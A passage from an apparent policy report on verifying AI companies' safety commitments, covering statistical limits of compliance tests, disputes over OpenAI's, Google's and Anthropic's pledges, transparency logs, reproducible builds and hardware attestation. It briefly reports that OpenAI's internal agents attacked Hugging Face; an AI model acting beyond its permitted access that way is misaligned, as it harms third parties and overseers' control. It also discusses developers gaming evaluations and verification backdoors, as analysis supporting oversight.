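Suppose an auditor runs the 200 tasks from the rewritten clause, and the model enters a forbidden system in 34 of them, or 17%. The limit is 20%, so the company announces that it has passed. But the 200 tasks are only a sample of those the testers could have written, and a different 200 would have given a somewhat different score.

Statisticians express this uncertainty as an interval. If a model fails a share *p* of *n* tasks, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Here that is √(0.17 × 0.83/200), or about 2.7 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, from about 12% to about 22%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate roughly 95 times in 100. This one contains 20%, so the test has not established that the model complies. A model whose true rate was exactly 20% would score 17% or lower about one time in six.

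By the same formula, the whole interval falls below 20% only if the model fails 30 tasks or fewer, and above 20% only if it fails 53 or more. With 31 to 52 failures, the test can't show whether the true failure rate is above or below 20%. A longer test narrows this range. With just over 600 tasks, a failure rate of 17% would be low enough to put the whole interval below 20%. These figures assume that the tasks are independent. If the testers wrote 20 scenarios and made ten slight variations of each, the real uncertainty would be larger.

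A standard therefore has to specify in advance who has the burden of proof. If the company must prove that it complies, 34 failures are too many, but if the regulator must prove a breach, even 50 are too few. The parties could also agree that only the observed score counts, which is simple, but then they have to limit the number of attempts, because a developer that may draw ten fresh sets of tasks and report the best result has a better than 80% chance of reporting a failure rate of 17% or lower for a model whose true rate is 20%.

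The same arithmetic applies to xAI's 50% limit on the honesty test. Grok 4.1 Thinking, which the company released after the coding model, scored 49%, according to Gallagher. Even on a test of 1,000 questions, that score would have an interval of about 46% to 52%. The model met the limit as written, but the score is poor evidence that it lies less than half the time.

### Testers who get different results

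The interval accounts only for chance in the choice of tasks, not for differences between laboratories. Government testing bodies have studied those differences since 2024 through the international network of AI safety institutes. In the first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, its tendency to invent facts and its command of several languages. They reported that small differences in method could affect the results, as could techniques for making a model run more efficiently.

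A later exercise, led by Singapore, covered ten languages, including English, French, Telugu and Kiswahili. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and tested whether models would refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with a crime. The effectiveness of the safeguards varied between languages and types of harm. The institutes graded the answers partly with human readers and partly with another AI model, and the reliability of the grading also varied. When the human and AI graders disagree about whether an answer counts as a refusal, the score depends on whose judgement the standard adopts.

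The network then tested agents, which use tools to carry out tasks in many steps. The tests covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks, and the network focused on how to run them rather than on ranking the models. An agent's score can depend on how many attempts it gets, how long it may work and which tools the tester provides. If one laboratory stops an agent after 50 steps and another lets it continue to 500, they may reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

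Besides the test's name and version number, the standard therefore has to fix the settings, the tools, the number of attempts and the grading method. The surest way to do that is to have every tester run the same code. Even then, two laboratories should test the same model independently before anyone relies on the results, because the gap between their scores shows how much a future score may depend on which laboratory runs the test. If two competent testers typically differ by five points, a company that passes by three might have failed with a different tester.

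### How well companies kept earlier pledges

In 2023, the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from AI companies, such as testing models before release and protecting model weights. Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues later turned the commitments into a detailed scoring sheet and graded 16 companies on what each had made public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. Companies scored lowest on securing model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

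That zero reflects what companies disclosed, so a company that guarded its weights well but published nothing about it would get the same score as one that left them unprotected. The study is better evidence that outsiders could not check the pledges than that companies broke them. It recommends that companies disclose how they meet their commitments in a form that others can verify.

For the AI Safety Index, published by the American nonprofit Future of Life Institute, a panel of outside experts grades companies on their safety practices, including many they never promised to adopt. In the December 2025 edition, the highest overall grade was a C+. A low grade may mean that a company promised little, so the index is a weaker measure of whether companies keep their promises than a study that starts from those promises.

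The Midas Project starts from individual promises and looks for releases that break them. One case is GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, the first model OpenAI rated "High" in cybersecurity capability. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, that rating should have triggered safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developer's wishes. OpenAI conceded in the safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. It argued that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. It also acknowledged that it had no robust way to measure that ability. Two outside analysts, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was clear.

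Another case concerns the promise in Google's framework to run new evaluations when an update brings a "material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for hard problems. The new version scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson first told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on the older model and that the existing evaluations therefore applied, and later added that Google had done further safety evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation. Gallagher infers that users had been using an unannounced new model for seven days. This is plausible, but Google did not confirm it, and outsiders had no hash or other record to check it against.

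Anthropic changed a promise rather than breaking it. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pause development if it could not make a model safe enough. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, the company published a separate, thinner document to satisfy the law, and in February 2026 it dropped the commitment to pause from the original policy. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

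The Midas Project looks for failures and reports only those it finds, so its cases can't be used to estimate what share of promises companies keep. They do show how disputes start. OpenAI and its critics disagreed about when a safeguard applied, and Google and its critics disagreed about whether a model was new. A standard could have settled both questions beforehand, and an independent body could have ruled on them before release, but neither existed.

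### Rules that miss their purpose

One objection to precise rules is that a company can meet them without serving their purpose, as Alder and Birch could if their 200 questions tested the wrong thing. Developers can also train a model to pass a test they have seen, and a threshold based on the number of arithmetic operations used in training stops tracking capability as training methods become more efficient.

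Attaching serious consequences to a test result can also distort the measurement. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to design Anthropic's original policy, described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Finding that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced the company to slow down while its rivals kept going. Karnofsky does not think the pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. But if the people under such pressure also choose the test and interpret the score, a precise threshold lets them aim for the result they want.

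Gallagher argues that an audit of whether Anthropic had followed its document for SB 53 would be accurate but of little use. The auditor would probably find that it had, because in Gallagher's view the company designed the document to be easy to comply with.

The objection is sound, but it does not favour vaguer rules. A rule that requires "robust internal controls" can miss its purpose just as badly, and nobody can show that it has. It helps to write the purpose next to the test, so that critics can argue that the test no longer serves it, and to keep some of the test tasks secret and replace them regularly. The parties also need a way to revise the test that does not let a company weaken it alone. The RAISE Act requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year, but the developers do the revising themselves.

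### Who writes the standard

The other main objection is that whoever writes a standard can shape it to suit themselves. Under the Accord, the six signatories will meet regularly to set standards and best practices for their own conduct. The best reason to include them is that they know the technology better than almost anyone else. But they would also bear the cost of a strict rule, and they are large enough to handle paperwork that could put a smaller competitor out of business.

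Government can cause the same worry. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary federal framework for reviewing frontier models before their wider release. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the public did not know which models the framework covered, what its thresholds were or which "trusted partners" would get early access. The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model is covered, and the benchmarks for that decision may be classified. According to one source, only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework, and smaller and open-source developers feared that it would entrench the largest ones. In September a group of advocacy organisations asked the president to publish the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

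There is a case for keeping the questions in a test for attack skills secret, because developers could train for a published test and attackers might learn from it. Those reasons don't apply to the threshold, the list of companies with early access or the appeals procedure, and outsiders need to see all three to tell a fair standard from one written to benefit its authors.

It is hard to keep the setting of standards independent of the companies, because few people have the necessary expertise and they change jobs. Of the contributors to *Trust but Verify*, one author has since joined Anthropic, another now works for the California emergency office, and an adviser, Dean Ball, has moved to OpenAI. These moves don't show bias, but they do mean that an outside expert on a standards committee may be a future or former employee of a company that the standard binds.

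A company's support for regulation doesn't prove much either. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI opposed SB 53, then asked California to strengthen it in August 2026, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. A company might make such a request because it has learnt a lesson, wants to repair its reputation, or wants to bind its competitors. The text of the proposed amendments is better evidence than the company's motive.

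Ball has argued that SB 53 is right not to prescribe standards, because the technology changes too fast for legislators, and technologists should take the lead. Gallagher agrees that legislators shouldn't write the technical details, but disagrees that companies are the only alternative. In American accounting, the rules come from the Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private nonprofit overseen by a federal regulator, and no company writes the rules for its own accounts. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a similar system for AI, in which the government sets the outcomes and licensed private bodies compete to develop methods of achieving them. Developers that can choose among those bodies may favour the most lenient, so the government would also have to check the bodies against the outcomes it had set.

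## Common repositories of tests, code and records

Companies bound by a standard, regardless of who wrote it, have to run the same test on the right model and keep the results where others can check them. They need a common repository for this, a term that covers four kinds of store, each of which supports a different claim.

| Repository | What it holds | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
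|---|---|---|---|
| Shared test code | Questions, scoring rules and the program that runs them | What the agreed test is | Whether a company ran it on the right model and reported every run |
| Model register | Names, dates and hashes of model files | That a file produced today matches the one registered earlier | What the model can do, and whether unregistered models exist |
| Source code deposit | A developer's code, in the hands of a neutral party | What the developer handed over, and when | Whether the running program came from that code |
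| Open verification tools | The code of the programs that check claims | How the checking works | Whether anyone has examined it closely, and whether inspectors run that version |

### Tests that everyone can run

The UK AI Security Institute's Inspect is a free toolkit for testing language models. The institute published the code in May 2024 and uses it for many of its evaluations of frontier models.

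A test in Inspect has three parts: a dataset of questions with expected answers, a "solver" that sets how the model works on them, and a scorer that grades the result. One example in the documentation uses short stories about people who move objects around, with questions such as where Hannah will look for her sweater. The solver makes the model reason step by step, answer, and then criticise its own answer. Another language model grades the result. The parties need to share all three parts, not just the questions.

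Singapore's equivalent is Moonshot, from the AI Verify Foundation. It combines fixed benchmarks with red teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour. The international network of AI safety institutes used both toolkits in a pilot exercise, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025). Bucknall and colleagues think such general toolkits probably do not expose sensitive information about national infrastructure, which makes them easier to share with a rival.

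Testers can use the same code without sharing their records. Inspect keeps a detailed log of each run, but by default it saves the log to a folder on the tester's computer. Birch could therefore still publish only its best run and delete the other logs.

### Registers and deposits

A model register needs to list only each model's name, a date, a hash and the developer's signature. Something close to this already exists for models with public weights. Hugging Face displays a hash for each large file it hosts, so anyone who downloads a model can confirm that the file arrived unaltered. Developers of closed models could register hashes too, which would show whether the model a company sells in May is the one that passed its tests in March.

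The practice of depositing source code with a neutral agent, called escrow, comes from ordinary business. A bank that depends on a small supplier's program may insist on it in case the supplier goes bankrupt. Some American states require makers of voting machines to deposit their source code. Under an AI agreement, the agent could release the code to an inspector if a dispute arose, and the developer could not change the deposited copy beforehand.

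A deposit is useful only if it is complete. The escrow agent should try to build the working program from it, because a missing component may otherwise go unnoticed until there is a dispute. To be informative, an AI deposit would also need to include the model's weights, but an escrow agent that held the weights of several frontier models would be a very attractive target for thieves. Developers could instead deposit the code and a hash of the weights, keep the weights, and accept a duty to produce the matching file on demand. This protects the weights better, but a developer with something to hide could claim to have lost the file, so the agreement would have to treat a lost file as a breach.

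### How a transparency log works

Registers and test records need protection from whoever runs them. If Alder and Birch keep their records in an ordinary database, its administrator can change an old entry without leaving a trace. They could instead use a transparency log, a public record whose operator can add entries but can't alter or remove them without being detected. It uses a data structure called a Merkle tree.

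Take a log with eight entries, A to H:

1. The operator computes a hash of each entry.
2. The operator joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, so that A and B produce AB, C and D produce CD, and so on. Eight hashes become four.
3. The operator repeats this until one hash is left, called the root. It depends on every entry in the log.
4. The operator signs the root, together with the date and the number of entries, and publishes it.

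Suppose Birch wants to prove that entry C is in the log. It supplies the entry and the hashes D, AB and EFGH. The checker hashes C, combines the result with D to get CD, combines that with AB to get ABCD, and combines that with EFGH. If the final hash equals the published root, C is in the log. Changing a single character of C would produce a different final hash.

Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof that an entry is present. A log with 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries has 20 levels of pairing, so the proof takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes if each hash is 32 bytes. A list of all the entries' hashes would take about 34 megabytes.

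A similar proof shows that the operator has not changed earlier entries. Suppose the log had only entries A to D last month, and its root was ABCD. The operator now supplies EFGH, and the checker combines it with last month's root. If the result matches today's root, the first four entries are still there, unchanged and in the same order. Logs of other sizes need a few more hashes, but the proof stays short.

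A dishonest operator could still keep two logs and show one to Alder and the other to Birch, and each log would pass every test described so far. To guard against this, the two companies can compare the roots they have received, or independent witnesses can sign each root after checking that it extends the previous one. Two signed roots that can't belong to the same log prove that the operator cheated.

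A company can log the hash of a confidential report instead of the report itself, but hashing alone does not protect a secret with few possible values. If Birch logged the hash of its score on the 200-question test, Alder could hash all 201 possible scores and see which one matched. To prevent this, Birch should add a long random number to the score before hashing it, and reveal both together.

### False entries and missing ones

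A log cannot show that an entry was true. If Birch logs 12 correct answers when its model gave 60, the log preserves the lie, and only an audit can expose it. (A protocol called Attestable Audits combines such a log with protected hardware, so that the entry comes from the test itself.)

A log also can't reveal what was never entered in it, so the proof of presence doesn't help find a model that Birch trained and never registered. The parties can narrow this gap by making companies log the start of each test run, with the model's hash, before they see the score. If a company logged ten starts but only one result, the others could ask what happened in the other nine runs. This works best when an auditor holds the test questions and releases them one run at a time, because a company with its own copy of the test could still practise in private.

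### Web certificates

Transparency logs have been tested longest on the web. When someone visits a bank's website, the browser checks for a certificate, a signed statement that a cryptographic key belongs to that site. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates, and for a long time any of them could issue one for any site without the site's owner finding out. In 2011, intruders broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and created a false certificate for Google, and someone used it to spy on people in Iran.

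Google engineers developed Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for certificates. In September 2015 the logs showed that a certificate authority run by Symantec had issued certificates for Google's domains without permission. Symantec first reported 23 improper test certificates. Google quickly found more in the logs, and Symantec then admitted to another 164 for existing domains and 2,458 for unregistered domains. The shared logs had allowed outsiders to show that Symantec's own account was incomplete. Chrome later stopped trusting Symantec's certificates.

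Public logs help only if someone checks them. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian authority Fina issued 12 unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a service run by the internet company Cloudflare. The certificates appeared in public logs that Cloudflare monitors, but the company did not notice them until September 2025. It conceded that its alerts had failed to cover this kind of certificate.

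The logs can also fail. In 2021 a single wrong bit, probably caused by a hardware fault, corrupted one entry in a log called Yeti 2022. The operator had already signed a root that no longer matched the entries, and could not repair the log without rewriting it, so it had to close the log to new entries. The damage was limited because browsers require certificates to appear in more than one log. An AI agreement would also need several logs to limit the damage if one failed.

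The system works largely because browsers enforce it. Since 2018, Chrome has rejected new certificates that come without evidence of logging, so an unlogged certificate is almost useless. AI has only a partial equivalent. Cloud companies could refuse to host an unregistered model, and business customers could refuse to buy it, but a developer can run one on its own chips for its own research without anyone's permission. Registration is therefore easier to enforce for models on sale than for internal ones, such as those that attacked Hugging Face.

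### Slot machines and voting machines

Gambling regulators check the software in slot machines against an approved copy. A manufacturer submits the program to a laboratory, the regulator approves it and records its digital fingerprint, and inspectors later check machines on the casino floor against that fingerprint.

In the early 1990s Ronald Harris, a technician at the Nevada Gaming Control Board, used this procedure to commit fraud. The approved record was accurate, but Harris altered the devices that inspectors used to compare machines with it. When an inspector tested a machine, the device installed a hidden program that made the machine pay out if a player inserted coins in a certain pattern.

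Approved software can also be flawed. In 2014 a casino in St. Louis noticed unusual winnings on some older machines. A Russian group had worked out how the machines generated their random numbers. Players filmed the screens, and colleagues calculated when to press the button. Nobody had altered the machines, so a comparison of hashes would have found nothing wrong. It would also miss the flaws in an AI model that was approved after a weak test and not altered since.

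The US National Institute of Standards and Technology keeps hashes of election software in a reference library so that officials can check their own copies. Such a record helps only if someone checks software against it. California had a list of certified voting software in 2003, but a state audit that year found that the manufacturer Diebold had installed uncertified versions in all 17 counties that used its machines.

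### Why rivals might publish their verification tools

A fraud like the one in Nevada would be much more serious in a treaty. If the United States wrote the program that checks Chinese data centres, China would suspect it of containing a hidden means of spying, and the United States would suspect the same of a Chinese program. Writing the program together does not remove the suspicion, because, as Bucknall and colleagues warn, a participant could insert a "verification backdoor", a concealed flaw that lets that participant appear to comply when it does not.

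One proposal is to develop verification tools in the open and pay large bug bounties to people who find flaws. Each government can then have its own experts read the code, and the bounties give outsiders a reason to read it too. Bucknall and colleagues add that developing the tools jointly makes it more likely that both sides will trust them and be able to run them on their own equipment. They judge research on verification methods to be one of the less risky areas for cooperation between rivals, because much of it reveals little about how to build a more capable model. Work on chips is an exception, because designing the checks may require detailed knowledge of sensitive hardware.

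Openness alone does not make code secure, as the attack on XZ Utils shows. XZ Utils is a small open-source program that compresses files on many computers. A contributor using the name Jia Tan spent about two years gaining its maintainer's trust, then early in 2024 added a backdoor that would have given its owner access to those computers. The contributor hid the backdoor in files that looked like test data, and the instruction that activated it appeared only in the packaged release, not in the public source code. The engineer Andres Freund discovered it that March because remote logins were taking half a second longer than usual.

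A bounty would not have persuaded the attacker to confess, since a state would pay far more for a working backdoor. It can only attract independent searchers, and until recently few people had the skill to search. AI models now do much of this work. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes how Anthropic's models found a fault in Caliptra, an open design for the part of a chip that decides which software the chip may start. Engineers have since fixed the fault, which could have let the chip run unverified software. A similar fault in the chips of a monitored data centre could let an operator defeat the monitoring.

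In the same experiments, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 old versions of programs that contained 21 known bugs. The model found 11 when it reviewed the code without further help, and 20 when the researchers also told it which rule each program should obey. This suggests that parties who publish a verification tool's code should also publish the rules the tool has to follow.

### Proofs that a computer can check

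A search for bugs can miss some of them. In formal verification, engineers write a specification, an exact mathematical statement of how a program should behave, and prove that the program satisfies it for every permitted input. A small program called a proof checker confirms each step of the proof.

Formal proof used to be too expensive for most software. Proving seL4 correct, an operating system kernel of fewer than 10,000 lines, took about 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are packages of code that other programs reuse (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

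The project started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program many odd inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude turned 239 of these tests into proofs that the compiled program finishes normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, for any input under 64 megabytes. It had to fix bugs first in some cases.

The main attraction for rivals is that neither side has to trust the author of a proof. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it does not matter if an AI model writes nonsense, because the checker will reject it. China could accept a proof written by an American model after running it through a checker that Chinese engineers had written. Writing a separate checker is practical because the core of a checker is small. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that programmers have written the core of Lean,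 a widely used checker, in several programming languages, and a bug in one version is unlikely to recur in another.

The proofs for the 123 libraries cover only the 239 tested entry points, not everything the libraries can do. They assume a program that does one thing at a time, on a RISC-V processor, with a fixed amount of memory and a simplified model of the Linux operating system. Most data centres use other processors. More importantly, a program that never crashes can still give wrong answers, so an inspector's tool that reported "match" for every pair of hashes could pass a proof of this kind.

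Someone therefore still has to decide what to prove. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes the specification and the assumptions behind it. They work for a firm that sells this expertise, but their argument doesn't depend on their word, because no checker can detect that a correct proof is of the wrong property. Negotiators would have to agree on every line of the specification, though it is shorter than the program.

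Anthropic released FlashProve in November 2026 with researchers from several other institutions. It produces a cryptographic proof that a particular model generated a particular reply. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. FlashProve's public repository contains the program that makes the proofs and two programs that verify them. The verifiers, a fast one written in C++ and a slow one written in Lean, agreed on every test. The Lean verifier comes with a machine-checked proof that it accepts only the statements it should.

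Everyday users would run the fast verifier, so they rely on that agreement holding for untested cases. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), Anthropic also does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same system, and people have to compare them by hand. The program that makes the proofs has not been formally verified. This threatens secrecy more than cheat detection, because a faulty prover might leak information about the weights, while a sound verifier rejects false proofs whoever makes them.

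### Public tests in the training data

Publishing a test lets everyone run it, but it also puts the questions on the internet, where developers collect training data, so a model can learn them without anyone cheating. Anthropic checked for this in its bug experiments by asking each model about the 21 bugs without showing it any code. Claude Opus 5 and later models recalled between eight and ten of the ten bugs disclosed by the end of 2024, and at most one of the 11 disclosed afterwards.

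It is harder to tell how much the memory helped. The best model, Claude Mythos 5.2, found 15 of the 21 bugs from the source code. It found ten of the 12 that at least one model had recognised and five of the nine that none had. This gap is consistent with memory raising scores, but the unrecognised bugs may simply have been harder.

A transparency log can make secret test questions easier for developers to accept. If an auditor logs a hash of the questions before the test and reveals the questions once they are retired, the developer can confirm that the auditor did not swap in harder ones after seeing the model.

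### One flaw in every copy

A flaw in a shared tool affects everyone who uses it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview found a fault in wolfSSL, an open-source cryptography library in billions of devices, that let an attacker forge certificates and impersonate a bank's website. The maintainers have fixed it. Such flaws can last a long time in public code. Anthropic looked at 25 major open-source projects and found a 21-year-old flaw in which turning on one setting disabled another that required users to prove their identity (TechRadar, *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues*).

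A second tool, written independently for the same specification, gives some protection because the two will probably not fail in the same way. Having two tools costs more, however, and the parties need a rule for what to do when their results differ. AI models find flaws faster than volunteer maintainers can fix them, so the parties to an agreement that depends on open-source code should pay for its upkeep.

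### Versions that drift apart

Two companies can both truthfully say they used Inspect or Moonshot and still have run different programs, because shared code keeps changing. Inspect was at version 0.3.224 on 20 May 2026 and had reached version 0.3.271 by 26 September (UK AI Security Institute, *inspect-ai 0.3.271*, 2026). Besides the original Moonshot toolkit, there is a separate version for automated testing, *moonshot cicd*, from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority.

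The parties can fix the version of a test by giving its hash in the agreement. But a fixed version keeps its bugs, so they have to decide who may approve an update and whether older results remain valid. Running the old and new versions on the same model for a while would show how much the update changes the scores.

### Signatures that wear out

A treaty that lasts for decades may outlast the cryptography that protects its records. *Claude Mythos Preview uncovers mathematical flaws in cryptographic security* (Shah, 2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature method designed to resist quantum computers. An AI model found the weakness after experts had studied HAWK for more than two years and thought it secure. Once a signature method is broken, a forger can produce a signed test report with any date, and nobody can tell it from a genuine one by the signature alone.

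The repository's operator has to be able to replace its signature method before the old one fails. It can sign the current root again with a new method, which protects every earlier entry at once. Signing with two unrelated methods from the start gives the operator more time to react. Replacing a weak hash function is harder, because the operator has to compute new hashes from the original files. If a developer registered only the hash of a secret model and later deleted the weights, nobody can renew that entry.

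## Showing that the software inspected is the software in use

Once an auditor has tested a model and logged its hash, the simplest way to check that customers are getting the same model is to hash the file on the developer's servers and compare the two hashes. Gambling regulators check slot machines this way. For an AI service, the comparison is too strict because even a harmless change to the file produces a different hash, and too weak because a match doesn't show that the service is running that file.

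### Where comparing hashes falls short

The comparison is too strict because developers often compress a finished model to make it cheaper to run. One method, quantization, might store each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. The compressed copy can behave much like the original, but its hash is completely different. An inspector who has only the hashes can't tell whether Birch compressed its model or replaced it.

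Compression can also make a model less accurate. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) compared a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, with an uncompressed version. The copy answered 51.4% of a set of general-knowledge questions correctly and the uncompressed version 58.9%, although the two runs also differed in how much text the model could take in at once. The share of toxic answers was almost the same, at 2.4% and 2.6%. A safety test of one version may therefore be good evidence about the other on some measures but poor on others.

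Comparing hashes is too weak a check because a hash of the weights covers only the weights. *API-TAIL* (2026) reports that companies serving the same open model put different settings and hidden instructions around it, usually without documenting them. The software that turns the model's calculations into words can also go wrong. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug in Anthropic's version of this software that went unnoticed for weeks and that a hash of the weights would not have revealed. The bug stopped the software from picking the most likely words, so the model sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into its answers to English questions.

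A developer could register hashes of the instructions, filters and code as well as the weights. The comparison would then cover the whole service, but rewording a single instruction would make it fail.

Both versions of the check give little assurance if the developer's own computer calculates the hash, because Birch could program its server to hash the approved file and run a different one.

### The CSET scheme of 2021

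*AI Verification*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), made an early proposal to use hashing on military machines (Mittelsteadt, 2021). To confirm, for example, that no AI controlled a drone's weapons, inspectors would examine only the parts of the drone's software that mattered for the treaty and trace where those parts got their commands. They would then record a hash of the inspected code and compare it with a new hash on later visits.

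Mittelsteadt also suggested two devices for use between visits. One would hash the drone's software at intervals and broadcast the result. The other would measure the faint electromagnetic radiation that computers give off as they work. These signals are too garbled to identify a program, but a change in their pattern could mean that the program had changed. Both devices were theoretical, and Mittelsteadt left engineers to determine whether they would work.

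The scheme suits a drone better than an AI service. A data centre's mix of work changes constantly, so a change in its radiation would mean little, and developers update their models often. The hashing device also has to hash the software that is actually running, and both sides have to believe that it does. Newer proposals try to solve this by building the hashing into the processor.

### Reproducible builds

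A hash of a running program helps an inspector only if the inspector knows which source code the program came from. The compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, often produces slightly different files from the same code, because it may record the date, the name of a folder or the order in which it read its input. The hashes then differ, and an inspector can't use them to tell whether the cause is a recorded date or a hidden function.

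A reproducible build removes these accidental differences. The developer gives inspectors the source code, a list of the exact tools it used and scripts that keep details such as dates and file order constant. Anyone who builds the program this way gets an identical file, down to the last bit. If its hash matches the hash of the program on Birch's servers, that program came from the code the inspectors read. This kind of comparison could have exposed the backdoor in XZ Utils, because the instruction that activated it was missing from the public source code.

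The parties still have to check the compiler, since a compromised one would give every inspector the same bad file. Weights are harder to verify, because rebuilding a large model to see whether it comes out the same would mean repeating an expensive training run.

### Trusted execution environments and attestation

With a reproducible build, an inspector can work out which hash to expect. Attestation is meant to show that a remote machine is running the program with that hash. It relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. The processor encrypts the TEE's memory with keys that the machine's owner doesn't have, so even the operating system shouldn't be able to read it.

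In outline, attestation works like this:

1. When the TEE starts, the processor hashes the software that it loads.
2. The inspector sends the machine a random number.
3. The processor signs the hash and the random number with a secret key that never leaves the chip. The random number shows that the reply is new and not a recording of an earlier one.
4. The inspector checks the signature with the help of the chip maker's public key, and compares the hash with the one from the reproducible build.

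*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes that the strength of this evidence depends on how well the manufacturer built the TEE, whether the list of approved hashes is up to date, and how far the inspector trusts the manufacturer's signing system.

The processor's hash covers only the software it loads at the start. If a developer sends in the weights later, the program inside the TEE has to hash them itself. The inspector can rely on that second hash because the first hash identifies the program that computed it.

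### A confidential test, step by step

Schnabl and colleagues combined these techniques in a protocol for a developer that won't reveal its weights and an auditor that won't reveal its questions.

1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test code and the questions.
2. If the model is too big for the TEE that will run the test, the developer can first send it, encrypted, to a TEE that compresses it. This TEE signs a statement that links the hash of the compressed copy to the hash of the original.
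3. A fresh TEE starts from a published set of software and creates a pair of keys. Its attestation covers both the software and the public key. The developer and the auditor check the attestation, then encrypt the model and the test so that only this TEE can open them.
4. The TEE runs the test in a closed-off compartment, where neither the test code nor the model's code can interfere with the rest of the system. It produces a single overall score.
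5. The TEE signs a statement that ties the score to the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions, and publishes it in a transparency log.
6. When a customer wants to use the model, another TEE fetches that statement, loads the model and refuses to run it if the hash doesn't match. The customer sends a question in encrypted form. The answer comes back with a signed statement that links it to the question, the model and the test score.

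The second step solves the problem of the compressed copy, since the signed statement explains why the two hashes differ, but it doesn't show that the two versions behave alike. The protocol lets a developer serve the full model when only the compressed one has been tested. A strict standard would have to forbid this, or at least require evidence that the difference between the versions doesn't matter for the risk in question. The protocol can cover hidden instructions and filters, but only if the developer runs them inside the TEE.

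Schnabl and colleagues tested the protocol on servers rented from Amazon. Amazon's TEE could not use graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, so the model ran on ordinary processors. The researchers sent it 500 prompts for each of three tests, which covered general knowledge, summarising and toxic replies. The table shows the results, with speed and cost measured in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes.

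| | TEE on ordinary processor | Ordinary processor without TEE | GPU without TEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |

Schnabl and colleagues put the cost at 21.7 times that of a GPU, but this figure is for an ordinary processor without a TEE. With the TEE, the cost was about 48 times that of the GPU. The TEE roughly doubled the cost because it needed a larger machine, and the rest of the increase came from not using a GPU.

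If a model wrote 500 tokens in reply to each of the 200 questions in Alder and Birch's test, the prototype would take about 15 hours and cost $5.80, compared with eight minutes and 12 cents for the GPU. An auditor can wait 15 hours, but customers can't wait minutes for each reply, so the last step of the protocol was not yet practical on this hardware.

### Confidential computing on GPUs

Newer GPUs can work as part of a TEE. The processor and the GPU each attest to their own state, and the hardware encrypts the data that passes between them. Schnabl and colleagues expected that running their system on these chips might cost as little as five times what ordinary computing costs.

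The hardware has since done much better than that. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran a model with 229 billion weights on Nvidia's B200 chips with and without the protection. The protection slowed the model by about 1.5% on four chips and 3% on eight. Training on eight chips slowed by 10% to 13%. Badly configured software lost 30% to 40% of its speed. Most of the slowdown came from encrypting commands and the traffic between chips, while the calculations themselves took almost no longer.

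Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company that sells this kind of protection, and they measured only its speed and assumed it was secure. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports a worse result for an older chip. Protected use of a single H100 was feasible, but protection added a delay large enough for users to notice and consistently reduced the amount of work the chip handled.

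Both studies used a single machine. Companies may spread the largest models over many machines, and Asad and Grunseid expect protection to be harder there but didn't measure it. But for a model that fits on one server, speed is no longer a good reason to refuse attestation.

### Comparing a service's answers with the audited model

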